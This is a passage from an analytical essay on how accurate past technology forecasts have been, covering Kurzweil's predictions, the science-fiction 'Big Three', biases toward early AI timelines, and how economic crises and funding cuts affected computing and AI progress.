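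Vague wording accounts for part of it. Kurzweil wrote of personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. The prediction was probably right if he meant that such computers would be on sale in 2009, but wrong if he meant that people would commonly wear them. Readers who discussed Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call a product common once it was on the market. They also suggested, in his favour, that volunteers might mark a prediction false because they had not heard of the latest technology.

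Leniency about dates also affects Kurzweil's score, but it explains little of the gap, because the "essentially correct" group adds only 8 percentage points. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Few people would mark that wrong, and allowing an extra year or two on a ten-year forecast is stricter than the three years that Fye and colleagues allowed.

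The way compound predictions are scored can greatly change the result. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first part false and the second part true. Kurzweil scores 50 per cent if each part counts as a separate prediction. If the sentence counts as one prediction, he scores 0 per cent when both parts must be right, or 100 per cent when half-right answers are rounded up to "correct".

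The second rule seems best for this sentence, because it was already obvious in 1999 that local roads would stay ordinary. But splitting statements doesn't always help the forecaster. If four statements all depend on one invention that never arrives, a scorer who counts them separately records four errors, where Kurzweil might record one.

The volunteers' figures are the most useful in the table. The volunteers had no reputation to protect, they worked from a common set of instructions, and more than one of them assessed the predictions for each year. A fair summary of Kurzweil's record is that 30% to 40% of his statements were at least roughly true after ten years, and about a quarter were after twenty.

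### Is Kurzweil right but late?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the facts right but the dates wrong. This can mean either that everything arrives about ten years late or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks, and the two versions are easy to confuse. For the 2009 predictions, made in 1999, both give 2019. For the 2019 predictions, the first gives 2029 and the second 2039. For the singularity, which he forecast in 2005 for 2045, they give 2055 and 2085.

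Some predictions have come true late. Reliable speech recognition and translation apps that people can use in conversation arrived only shortly before 2020. One reader who discussed Armstrong's results argued that Kurzweil's predictions about software had been much better than those about hardware and biology. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 most of the world's computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms. The part about neural networks is probably true now because AI data centres have grown so much since then, but genetic algorithms remain a minor technique.

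The same passage predicted that carbon nanotubes would be widely used in computer circuits and that electronic memory would have completely replaced rotating discs. In 2026 chips are still made of silicon and data centres still buy hard disks. Of these predictions, the one about neural networks came true late, and the two about hardware have not yet come true.

Kurzweil expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but became true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. The technology had been good enough for about a decade, but most people had preferred to meet in person. A supporter could call the predictions a year late, but they came true because of the pandemic, and the one about teaching became false again when schools were able to return to their classrooms.

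Kurzweil's forecast about lifespan fits neither version. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink as they aged. Luu reports that by 2016 Kurzweil was predicting this for 2029. An event that is merely late should still get closer as time passes, but in 15 years the predicted date had moved 18 years later, leaving the event further away than before.

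Luu attributes the error partly to Kurzweil's habit of rounding up. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, when the actual rise was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide rise also came from poorer countries catching up by reducing early deaths, which is weak evidence of how fast the longest lives can lengthen.

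The claim that Kurzweil is right but late gets easier to defend as time passes. Most inventions remain in existence once made, so the score of an old list of predictions tends to rise, and almost anything physically possible may eventually come true. The claim is therefore worth testing only if it specifies a delay. If the delay is ten years, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029.

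### Three science-fiction writers

Kurzweil might be an unusually bold forecaster. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for getting it right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

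Arb's staff gathered about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, searched it for predictions, and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated how difficult it had been, from 1 for something already known to 5 for a prediction with no trend behind it. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives these totals for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

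| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. But he also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

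These percentages leave out ambiguous cases. If those count as failures, the rates fall to 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein. A more serious problem is that most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb's staff generally assigned them the average lead time of the same writer's dated predictions, so the totals mostly show whether something happened eventually. Only 25 predictions were difficult, purely technological and definitely dated. Of these, eleven were correct, seven incorrect and seven ambiguous, which is a respectable result, but from a very small sample.

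In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested how much the scores depended on the scorer by having AI models repeat part of the work on one of Asimov's articles. Ten of the predictions that one model extracted matched Arb's, and it gave seven of those the same score. Where they differed, its scores were generally harsher, even though Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

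Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes for Arb that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is more positive. In his view, people have repeatedly got 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right, in both Kahn and Wiener's list and Asimov's essays, and he thinks their real fault was stating them with far too much confidence. He argues that if science-fiction writers could do this with little effort, we should take seriously the forecasts of transformative AI that researchers have spent thousands of hours on. Karnofsky was defending his own thesis that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he chose the three writers before he knew how they would score.

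His argument depends on whether the correct predictions were difficult, and Arb's raters judged difficulty decades later, knowing what had happened. A success rate means very little without some measure of difficulty. In Luu's survey, the economist Bryan Caplan scores 100 per cent because he mostly bets against other people's rash predictions, while the physicist Michio Kaku, who makes rash predictions, scores 3 per cent.

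Luu also concludes that the accurate forecasters in his survey knew their subject deeply and learned from past mistakes, while the futurists applied a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject. He admits that he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison. If he is right, work improves a forecast only when it goes into understanding the particular technology and checking earlier errors.

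### Applying the record to one event

The success rates in these studies are not estimates of the probability of a singularity in 2045. The most relevant seems to be the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long lead times, but they counted an event as a failure if it came much too early as well as if it came late or never. They also removed forecasts with lead times of more than 20 years as outliers, while Kurzweil's had a lead time of 40. And most of the forecasts that researchers have scored concern ordinary inventions, which can succeed or fail without changing anything else, whereas a singularity would need a series of developments to go right.

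Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined how much the records of past forecasts can guide new ones and concluded that we can learn disappointingly little from them. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, had weak incentives to be accurate, and often worded their forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge whether they had come true. One of his examples, from 1964, is a forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Forecasts of human-level AI raise the same question of what counts, and if the forecaster didn't specify, it cannot be settled afterward with a better scoring method.

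These studies also contain fewer independent tests than the totals suggest. One reader who discussed Armstrong's results pointed out that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together. Many of Kurzweil's 105 statements about 2019 similarly rest on a few assumptions about hardware, virtual reality and the brain. The 3,078 judgements show how consistently people score those statements, but they amount to far fewer than 3,078 tests of his method.

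The record is still good evidence against taking a forecaster's confidence at face value. Kahn and Wiener were right about half as often as they expected, and Kurzweil credited himself with at least twice as many successes as the volunteers did. The record also gives a reason to trust a singularity forecast more on what computers will do than on curing disease or ending poverty, because computing is the field where forecasters have done best.

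All of these researchers started from lists of predictions, so none of them counted important technologies missing from those lists. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than the difficulty of judging vague statements, since an army can suffer as badly from failing to foresee a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives. A high rate of failed predictions therefore can't show that large changes are rare or slow. Since 2021, some AI abilities have arrived sooner than forecasters expected.

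## Why do forecasters favour early dates?

Every forecast that human-level AI would arrive by a date in the twentieth century was too early. This alone is not evidence of bias, because no forecast can turn out too late until such a machine exists. If a hundred people had picked dates at random between 1970 and 2100, every date that has passed would also have been too early. Evidence of bias has to come from how forecasters chose their dates and from which dates reached the public.

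Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made one of the best-known of these forecasts in 1965, when he said that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* (2014) quotes it alongside his 1957 prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967, which did not happen until 1997. His twenty-year deadline passed in 1985, and forty-one years later machines still cannot do all the work people do. Simon was not wrong because he was ignorant of the field, since he had helped to write some of the first programs that proved theorems.

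### Just in time to be saved

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's account of it. Maes took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two matched for each person.

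Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close a match had to be. Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law after her and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope attached to other technologies. The law states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Kelly's own collection of singularity dates gives it little support. Half of the forecasters expected to live to see the singularity, but only on the assumption that they would all reach 100. That assumption gives a forty-year-old another sixty years, and most published forecasts fall within sixty years of being made.

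Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran a larger test in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timetable for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timetable to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's expected date of death for 55 of the 95. If people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them, the predicted dates should cluster around their expected dates of death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22 per cent) fell within five years of that date.

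Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post on an earlier version of the analysis, shows how widely the predicted dates varied. Assuming that people live to 80 and counting each forecaster once, Sotala found that some expected AI 41 years before their own deaths and others at least 51 years after. Kelly's looser version, in which the predicted date only has to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, held for 31 of 65 predictions.

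Some matches will occur by chance. A sixty-year-old who thinks AI is twenty years away expects it at eighty, whether or not he worries about dying. Simon, born in 1916, forecast machines that could do his work by 1985, when he would be 69. That fits Maes's rule of seventy almost perfectly, but it misses by eleven years if his life expectancy is taken as 80. Such machines also would not have saved his life.

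*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the research group AI Impacts later cleaned the database. The group removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some missing forecasts, which left 65 in total. Forecasters' age and predicted wait were practically uncorrelated (−0.017). If forecasters chose dates within their own lifetimes, older people would predict shorter waits.

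Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading or a singularity might save someone from death, while human-level AI alone would not, so the wish to survive could affect forecasts of the first two but not the third. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, is an ambiguous case. He first predicted that medicine would outpace ageing in 2011, when he would be only 63, and later changed the date to 2029, when he will be 81. The wish to survive doesn't explain Vinge's dates well, since he thought the singularity might cause human extinction.

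### Twenty years, from experts and amateurs alike

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that people tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). The usual explanation is that a researcher who says AI is twenty years off gets credit for working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong.

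The clustering is real but modest, since about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the band and experts often differed by fifty years. The evidence for the motive is weaker still, because the figures record which lead times people chose but not why. Some may have chosen twenty years simply because it is a round number. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that forecasters need not wait for retirement, because the public forgets most predictions much sooner.

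Predictions by experts and non-experts had almost identical distributions, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. They had expected this because people become good at a judgement when they make it often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that practice at predicting the first human-level AI.

They also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and they took this as a sign that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with lead times short enough to run out by 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed group could contain few long ones. Armstrong also compared the charts by eye, without a statistical test.

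Armstrong and Sotala grouped all AI researchers together as experts, but AI Impacts separated out those working specifically on AGI and found a difference. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The 18-year gap could mean that AGI researchers know something the others don't, or that people who already think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

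### Always thirty years away

The saying that AI is always thirty years away, sometimes called Platt's law, grew out of a remark by Charles Platt. In a private communication, Platt told Vinge only that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.

The saying fits the data fairly well for the decades around 2000. In AI Impacts' version of the database, the median forecast had a lead time of about thirty years, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that forecasts from before and after 2000 have similar lead times. The saying fits the early years less well. All six public forecasts from before 1980 had shorter lead times than the median, as Simon's did, although respondents to a larger survey from that period were less optimistic.

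If the wait is always thirty years, the predicted date moves a year later every year. That could be reasonable if AI depended on a breakthrough with the same small chance of arriving in any year. With a chance of 2.3 per cent a year, the median wait is thirty years, and it stays at thirty until the breakthrough comes. But Simon and Kurzweil based their forecasts on progress already made, which ought to shorten the wait.

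A later forecast shows how hard it can be to tell habit from calculation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her six estimates of the computation needed to train such a system, based among other things on the length of a human childhood and on the whole of animal evolution, ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. Yet her median date was 2052, thirty-two years away, and four of the six methods gave dates within twenty years of 2050. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander writes that this agreement makes him somewhat nervous. A forecaster with so many uncertain inputs could adjust them, even without noticing, until the answer sounded sensible.

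Cotra's assumptions also suggest an innocent explanation for early dates. She expected the cost of computing to halve every two and a half years, the efficiency of training methods to double every two to three, and spending to double every two. Together, these trends multiply the effective computing available to a project by a thousand in about eight years. A thousandfold error in the estimated computing requirement therefore moves the date by less than a decade.

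The predicted wait for machines to outperform people can change suddenly, which a habit of saying "thirty years" cannot explain. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. As a group, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. That was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, so the predicted wait fell from 38 years to 24.

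### Which dates reach the public

A record of published forecasts can lean early even if no individual forecaster is biased. Someone who expects AI in ten years has a stronger reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has a stronger reason to print it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the further example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The way people collect forecasts can add to the problem. Kurzweil has a bet with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database of forecasts recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and omitted Kapor's.

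AI Impacts estimated the size of the effect by comparing public statements with surveys, where people give a date because they are asked for one. It roughly estimated that the median survey dates were later by less than a decade, although individual comparisons ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. This is still the best measurement of any proposed explanation.

Surveys of AI researchers do not correct for the selection bias that arises when people who are optimistic about AI choose to work in the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this bias could account for as much as two decades of the difference between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, but it cannot rule out that AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they knew more. Stein-Perlman and colleagues found that most groups they invited to their survey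 responded at similar rates, which is some evidence against bias in who responded but does not address bias in who entered the field.

Selection also affects which failures people remember. People still remember Simon's forecast because he was famous and it was specific and wrong. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed the field's early history and found that some but not all of the first AI researchers expected human-level machines within a couple of decades. A list of famous failures therefore makes the field look more reckless than it was.

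The effect of incentives is harder to measure. An author selling a book, a company seeking investors or a laboratory seeking a grant gains more from a near date than from a distant one, at least until the date passes. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The project would have been harder to fund if it had promised the machine in a century. But Armstrong and Sotala's figures do not separate forecasters who were raising money from those who were not. AGI researchers do give earlier dates, which is consistent with money influencing forecasts, but selection or superior knowledge would produce the same gap.

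### Many parts, one trend

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher figure, although the second outcome cannot happen without the first. This is the conjunction error, in which added detail makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely to come true.

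The error can also make dates too early. Suppose a predicted transformation needs three inventions, each with an even chance of being ready by 2045. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready by then is only one in eight, so a forecaster who gives 2045 as the date for the whole transformation is likely to be too early. To do Simon's "any work", machines had to see, handle tools, understand speech and use common sense, so a long delay in any one of these was enough to make his forecast wrong.

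The combined probability falls less when one advance solves several problems at once, as better machine learning has done for vision and speech. Alternative routes to the same goal raise the probability. If each of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence had an independent one-in-four chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 68 per cent. The conjunction error therefore counts heavily against Kurzweil's detailed picture of life in 2045, but much less against the simpler claim that somebody will build a machine as intelligent as a person.

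A forecaster who relies on one trend can overlook the separate parts of the problem. Armstrong and Sotala describe a common argument as "Moore's law hence AI". It holds that computers will match the brain in operations per second by a certain year, so they will match it in intelligence too. They distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which people can schedule tolerably well, from work that needs a new idea. Video games are work of the first kind, and they often come out late but seldom absurdly late. Proving the Riemann hypothesis needs a new idea, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will do it. Forecasters can use the growth of computing to date AI only if AI needs no undiscovered idea, and many never argued for that assumption. Simon made a similar leap from programs that proved theorems to machines that could do everything else.

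Relying on a trend can be reasonable. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, conclude that explicit models generally do better than expert judgement. They found it hard to imagine a history in which Moore's law failed while technological civilization, and perhaps a free market, survived. The growth of computing was thus a good basis for predicting computers, but the link between computing power and the event that forecasters wanted to date was weak.

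### The assumption that history has a direction

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disagreement about AI's future is fundamentally a disagreement about history. People who are certain that a transformation is coming assume that technology has a direction and will keep to it. The idea is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. He later extended it to human thought and calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

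Vinge wrote in 1983 that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and that this was "not important", so he was more confident that it would happen than about how it would happen. Kurzweil traces his law back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoids such language, but Fisher and Severini read him as treating technology as a force with its own momentum.

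Assuming that the singularity will happen favours early dates because it gives no probability to "never". Suppose a forecaster is certain that it will happen and thinks there is an even chance of it by 2045. If he then admits a 30 per cent chance that it never happens, and changes nothing else, the chance by 2045 drops to 35 per cent.

The criticism applies best to people who claim certainty. By 1993 Vinge was describing ways the singularity might not happen, and Bostrom says only that it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini reply that the expert surveys Bostrom relied on probably reflected singularity thinking already, but they inferred this from who took part and did not measure it. They also say that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. That asks too much, because steady or even slowing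 progress could be enough if little more is needed.

### The rapture for nerds

Critics have often compared belief in the singularity to religion. Popular Science calls it "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the world. Kurzweil has gone along with the comparison, answering "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists. The singularity and the rapture both promise an end to death and the arrival of a vastly superior being, and believers in both have responded to missed dates by setting new ones.

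The resemblance may help explain why the idea attracts people, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that grouping AI with the Rapture, rather than with space travel or energy, decides the answer in advance. Forecasts based on the price of computing also differ from revelation in their evidence, because anyone can check that price and may find the forecast wrong.

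A motive for holding a belief does not show that the belief is false. If a chemist owns shares in the company that makes her drug, her word that it works counts for less, but the result of a well-run trial counts just as much. Similarly, a forecaster's hopes are a good reason to discount a date that rests on his judgement alone, but not to reject a measurement that others can repeat.

Even if the Popular Science article was right about why people believed in the singularity, its explanation was no help in judging where the technology was going. In it the writer Ramez Naam, a critic of the singularity, argued that AI was not moving towards general intelligence and that engineers were only building better specialized systems. He pointed out that people had once expected a computer that won at chess to also write poetry and know right from wrong, but the machine that did win could do neither.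 A single AI system now writes poetry, converses, programs computers and proves theorems.

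## Do economic crises slow technology down?

Kurzweil thinks economic crises barely slow technology down. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth. After each one, he writes, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been had the recession not happened. He makes a stronger claim about computers in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), describing "a smooth progression for 110 years" with no trace of the Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), likewise saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy".

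If they are right, anyone who extrapolates the computing curve can ignore slumps and wars.

### How smooth was the curve?

Kurzweil's evidence is his chart of calculating machines, but even a severe setback would hardly show on it. He estimates that computing per dollar grew a trillionfold, or twelve powers of ten, over a century. Each power of ten takes up the same height on the chart, so if the price of computing had doubled overnight, the line would have dropped by only about one-fortieth of its total rise.

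In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices, about five times as many as Kurzweil, and found a much less even history of progress. Until the 1940s, performance improved by about 3 per cent a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. The trend then changed abruptly, in 1944 by Nordhaus's best estimate, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. His growth rates imply that the computing a dollar could buy rose by about 57 per cent a year in the decade after 1945, by 24 per cent a year between 1975 and 1985, and by 110 per cent a year in the decade after that.

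The Second World War appears in the record as an acceleration. Armies wanted machines that could break codes and calculate the paths of shells, and governments paid for some of the first electronic computers. In statements collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page covering 2022 to 2025, Kurzweil starts his curve in 1939, which leaves out the slow decades before that, including the Depression.

We can't determine from Nordhaus's figures how the Depression affected computing, because he fitted a single trend to all the years before 1945. With growth at 3 per cent a year, even a complete halt throughout the 1930s would have left computing only about a quarter below trend. The best pre-war machines ranged from ten to a hundred times the speed of a person calculating by hand, so a loss of that size would be too small to distinguish from the variation between machines.

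It is unclear whether the economy caused the slow decade after 1975, which followed the first oil shock and included two American recessions. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, and by his second method it fell in the 1960s and 1970s, so it may have begun before the oil shock. Part of it may come from a change in his sample. The typical machine in his data had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, probably because small personal computers had joined the large machines in the sample.

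### Losing ground and losing speed

A crisis can destroy some of what people have built or reduce the rate at which they build more. A lower rate causes a much larger error in a forecast than the destruction does.

Suppose the computing available to AI developers grows fivefold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the computing used to train the largest models. If a disaster destroys half of it and growth then resumes at the old rate, developers return to the earlier level in log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. If instead nothing is destroyed but growth slows to twofold a year, a thousandfold gain takes log 1,000 / log 2 = 10 years rather than log 1,000 / log 5 = 4.3 years, a delay of 5.7 years. The next thousandfold gain adds another 5.7 years.

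| What the crisis does | Delay to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Destroys half the computing, with growth unchanged | 5 months |
| Slows growth to twofold for two years, after which it recovers | 14 months |
| Slows growth to twofold permanently | 5.7 years |

How long a technology takes to recover from a loss also depends on how fast it was growing beforehand. At the 3 per cent a year that Nordhaus found before the 1940s, recovering from a loss of half would have taken 23 years. Kurzweil therefore has a point about modern computing, which can recover quickly from a great deal of destruction. But that holds only if growth returns to its old rate, which depends on people continuing to pay for it.

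### The Great Depression

American output fell by more than a quarter after 1929, and in 1941 almost a tenth of the labour force was still out of work. Yet Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argues that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He measures this by total factor productivity, which is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. By his calculation, it grew by 2.27 per cent a year over that period, compared with 1.97 per cent in the 1920s and 1.51 per cent between 1941 and 1948.

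The result depends on the end date. John Kendrick, the economist who compiled the data, compared 1929 with 1937 and found growth of only 1.6 per cent a year. Field objects that unemployment was 14.3 per cent in 1937, against 3.2 per cent in 1929. Half-idle factories look unproductive even if their technology is excellent, so he prefers 1941, when the economy was closer to full employment. War production had hardly affected the figures by then, since only 2.5 per cent of American military spending from 1941 to 1945 had taken place by the end of 1941.

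Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject the claim that the 1930s were the century's best decade for technological progress. American workers were becoming better educated, and Kendrick's figures captured only part of that improvement, so they overstated technology's contribution to growth. With a fuller correction, Bakker and colleagues find that output from the same inputs grew by 1.86 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98 per cent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 per cent from 1960 to 1973. Their correction seems justified, but it doesn't change the more important finding that technology improved a great deal while the economy was depressed. Over the twelve years, output from the same inputs rose by 25 per cent at their rate and 31 per cent at Field's.

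Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, gives three main reasons. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, which let engineers redesign the whole building. The number of researchers employed by companies rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Governments paid for highways, bridges, dams and airports, which made transport and distribution more productive.

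The second and third of these required companies and governments to keep spending through the slump, so the Depression is poor evidence that technology doesn't need money. No one can observe the 1930s without a depression, so research might have grown even faster in a healthy economy.

Field also disputes the common belief that the war laid the foundations of post-war prosperity. He finds that productivity in manufacturing fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, as factories switched to unfamiliar products and ran short of rubber and other materials. Most of what manufacturers learned about building bombers and cargo ships was no longer useful after the war. But the war transformed computing, because governments badly wanted computers.

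### Two AI slumps

AI research suffered two severe losses of funding in the 1970s and 1980s, and recessions do not explain either of them well.

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His report, published in 1973, found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He argued that programs that did well on small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then withdrew most of its support, and serious work continued at only a few universities. Lighthill had finished writing in 1972, so the oil shock of October 1973 could not have influenced his criticisms. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI funding in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted military money spent on projects with a clear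 military use.

Companies paid for the next boom. In the early 1980s, they bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Many ran them on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, while the American economy was growing. Ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to run the same software for much less money. Expert systems were also disappointing because they were costly to update and failed on cases their developers had not foreseen.

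Neither collapse would be visible on Kurzweil's chart. The Lisp machine companies failed partly because general-purpose computers were improving so quickly, and in Nordhaus's data computing improved fastest in the decade after 1985. A forecaster who watched only the price of computing would have missed that many people working on artificial intelligence were losing their budgets.

It is hard to estimate how much time AI lost to the cuts. Neural networks, which underlie today's systems, needed far more computing and data than anyone had in 1975, so extra money might have gone mostly into methods that later proved to be dead ends. But some neural-network researchers kept working despite the cuts, and a larger group might have found the useful techniques sooner. The early optimists had also helped cause the cuts by promising human-level machines within a decade or two, which made ordinary progress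 look like failure.

### The Mars landing that lost its purpose

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee appointed by President Nixon, recommended what America should do next in space. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), calls the achievements so far "only a beginning". According to NASA's history of the episode, the committee's long-term goal was to send people to Mars before the end of the century.

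Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes the committee's three options. The most ambitious included a space station for 50 people, a base on the Moon and a Mars landing in the mid-1980s, and would have cost $8 billion to $10 billion a year by 1980. The space news site Copernical reports that this would have required more than doubling NASA's budget. The cheapest option provided a station and a shuttle but left the date of the Mars landing open. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, favoured an early date. *Humans to Mars* quotes him telling the vice-president, "It could be the early 1980s."

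Nixon chose less than the committee had proposed. He approved the reusable shuttle but ended NASA's planning for sending people to Mars, Spaceflight Now reports. When the last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, he said people might not walk there again that century. Logsdon (2018) observes in *Lessons from the Past* that Nixon's own decisions between 1969 and 1972 ensured that this forecast would come true.

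The United States had a mild recession in 1969 and 1970, but the Mars programme did not recover even though the economy soon did. Apollo's main purpose had been to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Once that was done, neither the president nor most voters saw a reason to spend twice as much to reach Mars. In the table above, this counts as a loss of growth, and it has already delayed the landing more than forty years past the proposed date.

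We cannot tell whether engineers would have met the 1980s date if they had been given the money. They had not worked out how to keep a crew alive and healthy on a trip of two years or more, and large projects often run late. But anyone who extrapolated the pace of the 1960s would have been wrong about Mars even if the engineering had gone perfectly. Rockets had improved fast because a government was willing to pay almost any price for them, so a forecaster also had to estimate how long that willingness would last.

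### The crashes of 2000 and 2008

Kurzweil's claim that the economy snaps back fits the Depression better than the 2008 financial crisis. In *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) estimate that between 2005 and 2015, American total factor productivity fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its earlier trend. They attribute about 6 of those points to weaker research and slower adoption of new technology.

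Businesses adopt technology more slowly in bad times. Those short of customers or credit put off installing new methods, even ones that already work. One study tracked how 26 production technologies, from continuous steel casting to medical scanners, spread in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 2003. When output was 1 per cent below trend, adoption was roughly 4 per cent slower. In Britain, three internet technologies, including broadband access and online selling, spread about 75 per cent more slowly in the downturn of 2008 and 2009.

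The main objection to blaming the crisis, made by the economist John Fernald, is that productivity began to fall behind its trend in about 2004 or 2005, several years before the crisis began. Anzoategui and colleagues accept this timing. They attribute the slowdown before 2008 to research yielding fewer new technologies for the money spent on it, and most of the slowdown afterwards to slower adoption of technology. A drop in patent applications per researcher around 2001 supports the first explanation. The second is less certain because nobody records the adoption of technology across the whole economy. The team had to infer it from a model, with some help from data on what companies paid universities to license inventions.

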